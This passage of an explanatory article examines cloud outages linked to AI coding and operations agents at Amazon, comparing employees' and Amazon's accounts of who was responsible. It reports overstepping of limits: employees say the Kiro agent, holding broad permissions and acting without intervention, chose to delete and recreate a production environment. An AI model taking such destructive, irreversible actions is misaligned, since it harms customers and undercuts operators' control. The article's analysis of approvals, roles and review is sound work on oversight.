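# Cloud outages linked to AI coding and operations agents, and who answers for them

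## How AI agents came to change live cloud systems

Most large websites and apps run on computers rented from a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Engineers at these providers, and at the businesses that rent from them, now use AI tools to write software, and some of the tools can also change a system while customers are using it. Since late 2025, employees, leaked documents and press reports have linked such tools to several outages, periods when a service is unavailable or badly degraded. The best-known cases are at Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved in two AWS disruptions, one of them in December 2025, but called their involvement a coincidence.

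### Services, regions and production

A railway company that sells tickets through an app might rent computers, storage and a database from AWS instead of owning a data centre. Each of these is a service, and one can fail while the others keep working. The company also chooses a region, which is a group of data centres in one part of the world. If the app runs only in Ireland, a fault confined to the data centres in northern Virginia should not stop anyone from buying a ticket.

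Engineers call the live systems that customers use "production", and they try things out on test copies. A mistake that stops ticket sales in production would only waste somebody's afternoon in a test copy of the ticket app.

Passengers' searches and payments pass through ordinary servers. The control plane, the part of a system that configures and directs the rest, creates those servers, connects them to the network, lets them read the database and deletes them. When one server crashes, others can usually take over its work, but a wrong instruction in the control plane can reach every server at once or remove the database they all depend on. Engineers call the amount of a system that a faulty change can affect its blast radius. At worst, a faulty change by the railway's engineers affects their whole app, while one by an engineer at AWS may affect every customer of a service in a region.

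### How a change reaches customers

Suppose the railway wants to let passengers reserve a space for a bicycle. The engineer who takes the request first has to find out how the app stores seat reservations. The engineer can use an AI tool as an adviser at this stage, typing a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it. An AI tool may then write a few lines of the code or all of it.

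A colleague then reads the proposed change and approves it or sends it back. This is called peer review, and the term also covers a second person's approval of access to production before it is granted. Automated tests usually run as well. These are programs that book a bicycle space on an almost full train, cancel it, try to book it twice, and compare each result with the correct one. AI is now used at these stages too. AWS offers customers a preview of a tool that checks code changes for risks such as broken dependencies and excessive access rights, and writes and runs tests for each change.

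Once code passes its tests, a company can release it in stages. It gives the new version to perhaps one user in a hundred, watches the error rate for an hour or a day, and widens the group only if nothing goes wrong. If something does, engineers roll back, or restore the old version. Staged releases limit how many users a fault affects, but they take time, and some newer tools release code very quickly. In December 2026 AWS presented a version of its hosting product Amplify that moves an app from code to production in less than a minute, with private test environments and one-step rollback, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano*.

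Some changes bypass this path. An engineer with access to production can type a command that immediately enlarges a database, restarts a server, or deletes and rebuilds a broken set of machines. Nobody else reads the command first unless the company requires it, and no staged release limits the damage. Engineers often work this way to repair a fault when, for example, ticket sales have stopped and every minute costs money. An AI tool that can run commands can do the same. According to the Financial Times, the December 2025 disruption at AWS happened this way.

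An AI-assisted change is any change for which an AI tool gave advice, wrote code or carried out a step. The term covers more than AI-written code, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice by hand can bring down the ticket app, and so can an agent that runs a single command.

### What each kind of tool can do without a human

A chat assistant produces text. It can explain an error message or draft a command, but nothing happens to the railway's app until a person runs the command. The Financial Times described Amazon Q Developer as an AI-enabled chatbot that AWS had earlier relied on to help engineers write code. A chatbot can later gain the ability to run commands, so a product's name is not enough to establish what it did in a given incident.

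An AI coding agent is a language-model system that writes code and can also run commands and change files or systems to complete a task. An ordinary program passes the engineer's task to the language model, which outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs the next action. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person steps in. An early mistake can therefore affect many later actions before anyone reviews them.

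Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. AWS markets it as an advance on "vibe coding", in which people build an application quickly by prompting a model and accepting its output. According to Business Today's *AWS unveils new AI tools, expands Bedrock and Kiro capabilities*, a developer starts by describing a problem, and Kiro generates requirements, design documents and a list of tasks before it writes any code. The developer can review each stage.

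How much Kiro does alone depends on which mode the developer chooses. AWS opened a web version to paying subscribers in June 2026. StartupCafe's *Amazon Web Services lansează un asistent web pentru codare*, based on a company release, describes its two modes. In the conversational mode, the developer works through the code with Kiro and decides when it is ready for colleagues to review. In the autonomous mode, Kiro asks clarifying questions, makes a plan, writes and checks the code, and leaves a finished proposal for a person to approve. Each task runs in an isolated environment that the system deletes afterwards. As AWS describes it, even the autonomous mode does not put code into production itself.

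An operations agent is a language-model system that investigates faults in running services and proposes or carries out repairs. AWS previewed one, DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference in 2025 (InfoQ, *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, 2026) and made it generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). When an alarm goes off or a support ticket arrives, the agent compares measurements from the running system with recent code changes and releases, looks for a cause, and writes a repair plan that includes steps for checking and reversing the repair. According to AWS, it can also write instructions for a code fix, which Kiro, a separate AI system, then carries out.

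For its first months on sale, DevOps Agent could read a customer's systems but not change them. AWS gave it the power to make changes on 25 August 2026. Within days, Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new function on a sample application with a deliberate network fault. The agent investigated and wrote a plan to add a missing network route. Takayama told it to go ahead and clicked "Approve" when asked, after which the agent added the route and the application recovered. The agent needs this approval for every change, and it refuses to delete resources even when the operator approves. The trial shows how the approval step works, but it did not test how often the agent correctly diagnoses unplanned failures in real services.

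AWS has since announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, according to a machine-written MarketBeat news alert from December 2026, *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*.

Microsoft's equivalent is Azure SRE Agent. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, and SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Microsoft opened the agent to all customers on 10 March 2026 (Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*). Microsoft says it investigates incidents, automates repairs and "can take actions on your behalf". According to the Ignite 2026 conference news on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, it now also investigates faults across AWS and Google Cloud.

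### Roles, approvals and incident records

A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on to act in a cloud account. The railway might create one role that can only read error logs and another that can delete databases. A program in the first role cannot delete a database, whatever its instructions. Under the rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so AWS advises customers to give DevOps Agent read-only permissions for investigations. But Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its own AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. In December 2026, ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reported that AWS had since announced a product that gives every agent its own verifiable identity.

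With an approval prompt, the tool displays its next action and waits for a person to accept or refuse it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and StartupCafe adds that users configure which actions it may take. The engineer who set the agent to work often answers the prompt, whereas peer review requires somebody else. At AWS, a second person would normally have to approve the kind of change that led to the two disruptions.

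Companies rank incidents by severity. Sev1 commonly means the most serious incidents, such as a complete stop in ticket sales, and Sev2 means serious faults with narrower effects, such as failed payments in one country. Each company defines its own levels, so Sev2 counts from different companies are not directly comparable.

After a serious incident, engineers usually write a post-incident report, the organisation's account of what failed, why, and what it will change. Amazon calls its internal version a Correction of Error. These reports usually list several contributing factors rather than a single cause. A contributing factor is any condition that made the outage more likely, longer or larger, even if it did not trigger the outage.

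### How widely engineers use these tools

Amazon employees told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to code with AI every week and tracked adoption closely. The target is based on how many developers use AI, not how many changes they make with it, so a developer who asks a chatbot one question in a week counts the same as one who leaves an agent running all week.

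Use of Kiro has also grown quickly outside the company. AWS said in December 2026 that millions of developers had used it during the year and that its monthly users had increased nearly ninefold, according to CIOL's *AWS Reinvents Software Engineering With Shared AI Workspaces and Advanced Bug Detection*. Kiro was only months old at the start of that comparison, which makes such a large increase less surprising.

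Microsoft has published the largest numbers for operations agents. When it put Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March 2026, it said that it ran more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services, that they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents, and that they saved its engineers over 20,000 hours a month. These figures come from the company's own sales announcement, and the count of mitigated incidents does not measure how often an agent made one worse.

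Amazon also claims that the pace of change has risen. In December 2026, Martin Beeby, a developer advocate at AWS, described a study that grouped Amazon teams by how often their code changes reached customers. He said that teams which reorganised their work around agents slowed down at first and later reached a median fourfold improvement. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*, again machine-written, notes that he gave no further details of the study. If such a team releases four times as many changes and the same proportion are faulty, it also sends four times as many faults towards production.

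Wide adoption makes any single outage harder to interpret, because when most engineers use AI every week, some outages will follow AI-assisted changes by chance. The most direct evidence for or against Amazon's claim of "coincidence" would be a record of what the tool did. AWS says that DevOps Agent logs every reasoning step and action, and that CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, captures all of the agent's activity in the account that hosts it. But that account belongs to the organisation that runs the agent, so outsiders see these records only if the organisation publishes them or an employee leaks them.

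Even a complete log would not settle who is responsible. According to MarketBeat, Beeby believes that developers design the environment in which agents work and remain responsible for the results. An engineer might reasonably object if their employer chose the tool, set the permissions and tracked weekly use.

For each outage, we therefore need to ask whether the evidence shows that the AI tool contributed, meaning that the outage would have been less likely, shorter or smaller without it. If it did, we also need to ask who is answerable: the engineer who started the tool, the company that gave it access to production, or the company that made and sold it.

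## Employee accounts and Amazon's denial: the AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change the system, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that software needs to run. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the event but never made it public, so outsiders can only compare the employees' account with Amazon's.

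### What the employees and Amazon said

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. A senior AWS employee said that in this and one other incident, engineers had let the AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

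Readers cannot check how close these people were to the event. "Familiar with the matter" could describe an engineer who took part in the repair or a manager who read the internal report a month later. If all four had read the same report, they would amount to one source. Some may also have had a grievance. Gizmodo wrote that Amazon had reportedly steered its engineers towards Kiro and away from outside tools such as Claude Code, which the engineers apparently preferred. The best support for the employees' story is that Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, either when it answered questions from several news organisations or in the reply it later published.

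Amazon replied on 20 February 2026, after the story had led the news aggregator Techmeme for seven hours, GeekWire reported. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role" and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with manual action. The company, which prefers the word "interruption" to "outage", described the event as extremely limited, with no effect on computing, storage, databases or any other AWS service.

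That description of the scale is probably fair. If the railway in our example had run its app in the affected region, passengers could have kept buying tickets while its accountants waited to look up the month's cloud bill. Amazon also said that it received no customer inquiries about the problem, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because customers check their spending only now and then. Some may not have noticed that Cost Explorer was down, and others may have tried it, failed and come back the next day.

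In its published reply, Amazon described the affected region as one of 39 worldwide. It had told reporters that the region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026). Both counts are accurate, but the first makes the outage sound much smaller. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, wrote in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Cost Explorer failed for an entire partition, meaning a group of regions that AWS runs separately from the rest. He would be right if customers in both mainland regions depended on the copy that failed, but Amazon has not said whether they did.

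Amazon also called the event "brief" without saying how long it lasted. Thirteen hours is not brief, and Amazon has offered no other figure.

| Point | Both sides accept | Only the employees say | Only Amazon says |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI tool | AI had some involvement in the December event | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it selected deletion | The involvement was a coincidence |
| The effect | A cost-management service failed | The failure lasted 13 hours | The event was brief, affected one region and prompted no customer inquiries |
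| Access | The engineer had enough access to make the change | AWS gave its AI tools the operator's permissions and required no second approval | The role was misconfigured, and the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| The second incident | A second incident took place | It was a production outage that involved Amazon Q Developer | It took place outside AWS |
| Aftermath | AWS added safeguards | The outages were foreseeable | The safeguards reflect a habit of learning from every event, however small |

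### The disputed second incident

Several employees told the Financial Times about another disruption in the preceding months, in which engineers had used Amazon Q Developer. The newspaper reported that these engineers, too, had not needed a second person's approval. The published accounts do not give the disruption's date or duration, or name the system that failed.

Amazon described this incident in three ways within a short time. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the reply, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

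These statements can all be true. If Q Developer contributed to a fault in Amazon's warehouse software, no AWS service would have failed, customer-facing or otherwise. Amazon's "entirely false" is a denial that the event affected AWS, not that it took place or that engineers were using an AI tool at the time.

The first wording is still odd. Someone who knew the fault was outside AWS could have said so, whereas "customer facing AWS service" suggests a fault in an internal AWS system. If so, the first statement was true and the published reply was wrong. Two pieces of weak evidence support this reading. The senior AWS employee said "we" had seen at least two production outages, and AWS told The Decoder that it had added safeguards after "these events". But "we" might mean all of Amazon, and a press officer may have used the plural "events" carelessly. Amazon could resolve the question by naming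 the system.

For now, the cautious count is one AWS outage in which Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and one incident in an unspecified part of Amazon. Employees who spoke to the Financial Times counted at least two AWS outages, which Amazon disputes.

Some retellings have confused the two incidents. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* linked both to Kiro, but the employees named Kiro only in the December case and Q Developer in the other. Geo News also called the December event a "widespread blackout", which neither the employees nor Amazon have claimed, and wrote that Amazon refuted the report of the deletion, whereas Amazon disputed who or what was to blame for the event. Reuters and The Standard in Hong Kong placed both outages in December, but the fuller accounts of the Financial Times report date only the Kiro event to that month.

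### Testing the argument for "user error, not AI"

Amazon attributes the event to user error, not AI. It argues that the role was misconfigured and that any tool or manual action could have produced the same result.

The claim about the role is plausible, and the employees' account does not contradict it. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, Kiro's command would have failed and customers would have noticed nothing.

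It is less clear whose error this was. Engineers often work in roles that someone else has configured, and Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that this role's breadth was a surprise. If another team set up the role, the engineer using Kiro did not make the error. The employees also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, so Kiro would have received wide access wherever an engineer already had it. If so, a general practice also contributed to the damage, along with one badly configured role. How much blame the individual engineer deserves is a further question, and partly a legal one.

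#### Whether Kiro asked first

Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default goes further than the product's documentation. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, which AWS updated in August 2026, says that the version of Kiro for code editors starts in Autopilot mode, where changes to files take effect at once and the developer can review them afterwards. Kiro does ask before it runs a command, however, unless the developer has put that command on a list of trusted commands. AWS is less careful in its guide to the mode, Kiro's *Autopilot*, which says that the agent can run commands and make architectural decisions without asking for approval at each step.

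Deleting a cloud environment normally takes a command, so under the default settings the engineer should have seen a prompt. But developers can switch prompts off in advance. According to Kiro's *Managing tool permissions*, a developer using the command-line version can answer a prompt with yes, no or "trust". Trust lasts for the rest of the session and can cover one exact command, all commands that begin the same way, or every command. An engineer who grants broad trust to avoid approving harmless requests, such as reading error logs, can therefore approve a deletion hours before the agent proposes it. AWS advises developers to withdraw trust from the tool that controls AWS resources when those resources are in production.

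AWS had warned of this danger before the December event. In Kiro's *Security considerations*, last updated on 18 November 2025, it said that Kiro might interpret requests in unexpected ways and might delete resources, possibly affecting production. If asked to "optimize" a set of servers, for example, Kiro might shut down servers that were in use. AWS told developers that they were "responsible for all actions performed by Kiro" and should not switch off all the prompts in production.

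The warning helps Amazon's case, since an engineer who ignored it would have made a mistake. But it also weakens the claim that AI was irrelevant, because AWS had listed misread requests as a risk of using the tool.

No published account describes the engineer's settings or specifies whether AWS's staff use the same version of Kiro that customers buy. The engineer may have clicked "yes" on a prompt that named the deletion, or may have trusted that command, or all commands, earlier in the session. The second possibility better fits the senior employee's phrase "without intervention". The engineer gave some kind of permission in either case, but in the second the agent made the decision to delete.

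#### Whether a person could have done the same

Amazon is right that people can do this kind of damage by hand, as an earlier AWS outage shows. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) describes how a developer mistakenly ran a maintenance process on live data for Elastic Load Balancing, which spreads incoming traffic across a customer's servers. The process deleted records that the service's control plane needed, and the developer did not notice. Other engineers took hours to trace the errors to the missing data, and their first attempt to restore it failed. At its peak, the fault affected 6.8 per cent of running load balancers, and almost 24 hours passed before AWS announced that the service was back to normal.

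AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a February 2017 disruption to S3, its storage service. An authorised S3 engineer was following an established procedure to remove a few servers, but entered one part of the command incorrectly and removed far more capacity than the procedure called for.

The 2012 case closely resembles Amazon's version of December 2025. AWS normally required approval for each access to production data, but it had wrongly given a few developers permanent access. It responded by requiring approval for every incident, and it wrote that it already used this protection in all its services. In February 2026 Amazon announced mandatory peer review for production access as a new safeguard. The older rule concerned access to data and may not have covered the role that Kiro used. Even so, AWS had known for 13 years what could happen when one person can change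 production alone. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would have stopped the December 2025 deletion.

The developer in 2012, who ran a routine process against the wrong data, and the engineer in 2017, who meant to remove only a few servers, both had harmless plans but made mistakes carrying them out. By the employees' account, Kiro carried out its plan correctly, but the plan itself was the problem. A role that forbids deletion prevents both kinds of error from causing an outage. Bad plans also raise the question of how often the model produces them.

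#### How often it happens

"It could have happened with any tool" is a statement about possibility. An engineering manager who has to choose between assigning repairs to people and assigning them to agents needs to know about frequency. A rough formula separates the two:

expected outages = number of repairs × chance of a destructive command × chance that nothing stops it

In a hypothetical example, people and agents each carry out 1,000 repairs. People send a destructive command in one repair, and agents do so in ten. If both groups use a role that allows deletion and nobody checks the commands, we should expect one outage from the people and ten from the agents. If the role forbids deletion, we should expect none from either group.

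Amazon's claim about the misconfigured role concerns the last term of the formula, and its proposed remedy addresses that term for both people and agents. Its claim about "any developer tool or manual action" establishes only that the middle term is greater than zero for people. Agents could still be ten times worse than people, equally good, or safer. The number of repairs also matters, because agents that are as careful as engineers but complete more repairs will cause more outages.

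There are reasons to expect the middle term to differ between engineers and agents, some favoring each. An engineer who deletes an environment by hand has to find or type the command, which leaves a moment to notice what it will do, while an agent can go from plan to deletion in seconds. The engineer probably also knows who uses the service and how a night without it would affect them. An agent has only the information it was given. But an agent is unlikely to make a typing error like the one that removed the S3 servers, and it can run the same checks before every repair, which an engineer might find boring.

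Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no counts with the statement. A useful comparison would use repairs of similar difficulty, because agents given mostly easy work could have a low error rate and still be worse than people at the same job. The single outage in December is not enough to show whether mistakes are more or less common with AI tools.

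#### Root cause and contributing factors

Even if Amazon is right about the role and about what people can do by hand, AI may still have made a difference on this occasion. Gizmodo noted that although a person could have made the same error, no person made it in this case.

Whether Kiro contributed depends on what the same engineer would have done by hand with the same misconfigured role. If AWS's written instructions for this fault told engineers to rebuild the environment, most engineers would have deleted it too, and "coincidence" would be a fair word for Kiro's presence. If the fault required changing only one setting, the deletion came from Kiro's plan, and Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up without that plan. The published accounts do not describe the original fault.

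On the available evidence, Kiro's plan probably contributed to the outage. The employees called the outage foreseeable, which would be a strange way to describe the result of a standard repair. Amazon has not said that the engineer asked for a rebuild, though it has had many chances to, and that would have been a much simpler defence than the one it chose. But this is an inference from what people left unsaid, and the internal records could show it to be wrong.

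Much of the dispute comes from looking for a single cause. If we combine the two accounts, the role allowed deletion, no second person had to approve it, an engineer let the agent proceed, and the agent chose a destructive repair. If any one of these had been absent, the outage would probably not have happened. Something also slowed the recovery, since a ten-minute rebuild does not produce a 13-hour outage. When engineers name a "root cause", they pick one condition from such a list, often the one they can most easily fix. A list of contributing factors can include both the misconfigured role and the agent's plan, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

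AWS tells its customers that a Correction of Error, its process for reviewing incidents, is not meant to find whom to blame. Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025) objects even to the name, arguing that incidents are not simply the results of errors. By either standard, "user error" is a thin explanation, but it comes from a press statement rather than an engineering review, and the internal report may well be better.

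### The critics' case, and the best reply for Amazon

Quinn accuses Amazon of crediting AI with innovation when AI-assisted work succeeds and blaming the person who was supposed to supervise it when it fails. He adds that Amazon has been laying off thousands of engineers while pressing the rest to use AI tools, and that the peer review it promised depends on having enough people to do it.

He also finds Amazon's reaction more revealing than the outage. AWS usually responds to a routine failure with a short notice on its status page and to a serious one with what he considers a very good technical summary. He cannot recall it ever publicly demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. Yet Amazon published two such demands within three weeks when the stories involved AI. The second was about failures at its online store in March 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that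 Amazon again blamed user error.

This pattern is good evidence of what Amazon worries about. As GeekWire pointed out, Amazon sells agents to its customers as well as using them itself, so stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome. But the pattern reveals little about what happened to Cost Explorer, because a company with the same commercial interests would protest just as loudly about a false story. Quinn does not claim that it shows what happened, and he writes that he does not consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusually frequent or severe.

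He says that Kiro carried out the deletion through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds cloud resources from a written template, but he does not say how he knows. He also describes the new safeguard as peer review for AI-generated changes, whereas Amazon announced peer review for production access in general. A rule that covers everybody fits Amazon's view that the weakness was in the access, not the AI.

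The Decoder also objected that AWS introduced safeguards only after the incidents, which fits poorly with its claim that a user was at fault. This is weak evidence that AI was to blame, because companies often tighten their rules after purely human mistakes, as AWS did in 2012. It is a stronger argument against blaming an individual user. If the remedy was a company-wide rule, then the lack of that rule was a company-wide weakness, and no individual engineer could have been responsible for it.

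Amazon's best reply is that it named the cause it can most reliably remove. Nobody can guarantee that a language model or a tired engineer will never issue a command to delete something important. A role without permission to delete blocks that command from either one, and it will still do so when AWS replaces Kiro with another tool. An organisation that worked on the model's reasoning but left the role unchanged would still be at risk of another outage.

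Amazon could add that it followed its own advice. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists it as bad practice to identify only human error and then provide no training or automation that could prevent it. After the December event, AWS introduced both staff training and peer review.

This is a convincing case for fixing the role first, but it does not justify the words "not AI". The reply rests on the assumption that the agent will sometimes issue a destructive command and therefore needs a barrier around it, which makes the agent's output part of the explanation. Amazon could have said that an AI tool made a bad choice, that the choice should never have been able to affect customers, and that it had closed the gap. That statement would have matched the employees' accounts on almost every point, though it would have hurt Kiro's marketing somewhat.

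### What the internal report would need to contain

Amazon implied in its published reply that it had put the December event through a Correction of Error. In the outline AWS gives its customers, *Correction of Error (COE)*, the writer explains what happened, how it affected customers and the business, what the root cause was, and what data support these answers. An engineer could answer these questions honestly without settling this dispute, because none of them requires the writer to separate the agent's plan from the permissions that let it succeed.

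The most useful evidence would be the prompts. They would show whether the engineer asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, in which case the choice was human, or asked for a small repair, in which case the deletion came from the model. The report should also reproduce any other input the model received with the request, especially anything that identified the environment as production, because outputting a deletion with that information is a different failure from doing so without it.

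The session logs would come next, with the time of each proposed action, command and approval. They would show whether the engineer saw a prompt that named the deletion or had trusted commands in advance. They would also show whether the model issued an explicit delete command or made an edit that another program turned into a deletion, as might have happened if Quinn is right about CloudFormation. The recovery log would help explain why the interruption lasted thirteen hours. Kiro might have deleted the environment and then been unable to rebuild it, or it might have rebuilt the environment quickly and engineers spent the night restoring data.

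The report would have to list the role's permissions on the day of the interruption, who had set them and when, and what they should have been. It should also give the number of other AWS engineers with equally broad access. "Misconfigured" is the right word if only one person had such access, but if several hundred did, the employees were right to describe a general practice.

Comparing agents with people is the hardest part, and a report on one incident would not normally include it. AWS would need to count how often engineers working by hand had deleted or damaged production systems, do the same for agents, and compare each count with the number of similar repairs that group had carried out. It may already have much of the data, because Amazon says it reviews its Corrections of Error together. Near misses would be worth including, since an agent that often proposes deletions that engineers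 refuse is riskier than its outage record suggests.

Kiro's plan would count as a contributing factor, however badly the role was configured, if these records showed that the engineer had asked for a minor repair and that people who make such repairs by hand almost never delete a production environment. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" would be much easier to defend if the engineer had asked for a rebuild, or had read and approved a prompt that named the deletion.

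## Internal documents: the Amazon store outages of March 2026

In early March 2026 a series of outages hit Amazon's retail website and app, and internal documents about them reached journalists within days. The outages affected the store, not AWS, so they were not failures of a cloud provider. They are still relevant because the store's engineers work for the same company as AWS's engineers, under the same pressure to use AI, and with at least one of the same tools. The leaked documents are also unusually detailed, with counts of lost orders and an internal review that named an AI tool. Amazon has published nothing comparable about the December event.

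The Financial Times, Business Insider and CNBC each obtained some of the documents. Most other outlets quote those three, so a figure that appears in five articles may come from a single page that one reporter saw.

### Two outages, three days apart

On Monday 2 March, Amazon customers who added items to their carts saw wrong delivery times. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's marketplaces worldwide. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports that Amazon staff, in an internal review, named the company's AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the primary contributors.

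On Thursday 5 March, Amazon's store lost 6.3 million orders in North America, a fall of 99 per cent. Amazon's staff traced the outage to a change that somebody had put into production without following the formal process for documenting and approving changes. None of the published accounts of the documents connects that change to an AI tool.

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers met | Wrong delivery times | No checkout, prices or account details |
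| Lost orders | About 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Factor in the internal documents | Amazon Q, as a primary contributor | A change made outside the approval process |
| Evidence of an AI role | Yes | None reported |

Some headlines merged the two outages. AI Productivity's *Amazon's AI Coding Tools Contributed to 6.3 Million Lost Orders* links the AI tool from Monday's outage to the orders lost on Thursday, although the article itself gives separate figures for each outage. Amazon lost roughly 6.4 million orders on the two days, less than 2 per cent of them in Monday's outage, the one with a reported AI role.

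Reports disagree about the date of the six-hour outage. The Indian Express says the outage on 2 March lasted nearly six hours and prevented customers from completing purchases. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, places the six-hour failure on Thursday 5 March. Her date is more likely to be right, because the store lost nearly all its orders that Thursday, as expected if nobody could pay. Amazon's explanation at the time also fits Thursday better. A spokesperson blamed "a software code deployment", according to Mint's *Elon Musk's warning as Amazon probes AI-linked outages*.

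The counts of lost orders are presumably estimates, since Amazon would have to compare the orders it received with the number it expected. The published accounts do not explain the method. A shopper who gave up on Thursday and bought the same kettle on Friday might still count as a loss. But this error would probably inflate both figures, and it could hardly explain a fiftyfold difference between them.

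Public complaints are a much poorer measure. Downdetector, which collects reports of trouble from users, showed a peak of about 22,000 reports in the United States during an outage that cost Amazon millions of orders. It also showed minor trouble at AWS, which may still be consistent with Amazon's statement that AWS played no part. Drone strikes had damaged AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that same week, and people who cannot load Amazon's store may report the wrong Amazon service.

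AI could still have contributed indirectly to the Thursday outage. In *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik argues that tools that produce more code faster may disrupt the systems for checking and deploying it. An engineer with a dozen changes waiting for approval is more tempted to skip the process than one with three. But engineers also skip approvals because a deadline is close, colleagues have lost their jobs, or the form is tedious. Nobody has reported why this engineer skipped approval or how busy the team was, so the outage belongs with the cases where AI is only suspected.

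### The briefing note and the deleted reference

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's store, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He devoted the weekly operations meeting on Tuesday 10 March to a "deep dive" into the causes.

In a briefing note for the meeting, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" that had begun in the third quarter of 2025, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. They also wrote that engineers were using generative AI in new ways for which the company had not fully established good practices and safeguards. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the note linked only some of the incidents to AI tools.

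The Financial Times saw two versions of the document. According to Roytburg, somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting took place.

The deletion the newspaper found may have been an innocent correction. A colleague may have checked the incident records and found that AI had a smaller part than the draft suggested. Amazon's later count of one AI-related incident would support such a correction. Alternatively, someone may have removed a true but embarrassing line for fear that a widely read document would leak. The deletion fits both explanations. A full list of the edits would help to tell them apart, because a fact-checker would probably have changed other claims too, while someone worried about embarrassment might have changed only the line about AI.

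The original wording is useful evidence either way. Whoever wrote it could probably consult the incident records, and was writing for engineers who would notice a mistake, not trying to persuade a newspaper. But "factor" and "trend" are too vague to show how many of the incidents involved AI, or whether the tools had written code, run commands or only answered questions. A manager who wanted stricter controls might also have had a reason to put a new and worrying technology on the list.

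Amazon's reply covers a much shorter period than the note. The company counted AI-related incidents among "a few recent outages" in a single week, whereas the note described a trend of at least five months. Both counts would be correct if AI tools had a part in one outage that week and in several others since the previous summer. The trend might include the Q Developer incident that Amazon said happened outside AWS, though no published evidence connects the two.

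The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents on the retail site that week, but the press has described only the outages of 2 and 5 March in detail. Amazon called the incidents it reviewed separate and unrelated. This makes a common technical fault less likely, but the incidents could still share background causes, such as weak approval rules or a shortage of reviewers.

### Amazon's rebuttal: an AI tool and an outdated wiki

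Amazon published its reply on 11 March, according to Quinn. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools "in any way". In that incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said that the cause was nonetheless "unrelated to AI" and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It blamed its own systems for letting a user error have a broader effect than it should have.

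The company did not give the incident's date. It was almost certainly the 2 March outage, since that is the one the internal review named Q in connection with.

Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" in place of "an AI tool". Amazon may have revised its text, or the quotation may be wrong. The difference matters because the tool Amazon described only gave advice.

#### Why "no AI-written code" and "AI-assisted" can both be true

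Suppose the railway's ticket app reserves a seat for ten minutes while a passenger pays. An engineer asks an AI assistant to confirm how to set this time. The assistant finds a wiki page from two years ago, when the setting was in minutes, and replies that the correct value is 10. The setting has since changed to hours. The engineer types 10, and the app holds every abandoned seat for ten hours, so trains with plenty of room appear full.

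An engineer typed one number into a settings file on an AI tool's advice. That made the change AI-assisted, although no AI tool wrote any code and a search of the railway's software for AI-written lines would find nothing.

Amazon's denial is therefore compatible with the wording of the briefing note. The company objected to the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages. The note was about AI-assisted changes, but some coverage confused the two. PC Gamer's headline, for example, refers to "AI code". Amazon's complaint on this point is reasonable, and its denial deserves some credence because it was a specific factual claim about incidents that many of its engineers knew well, made in a week when those engineers were already passing documents to reporters.

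#### Whether the cause was "unrelated to AI"

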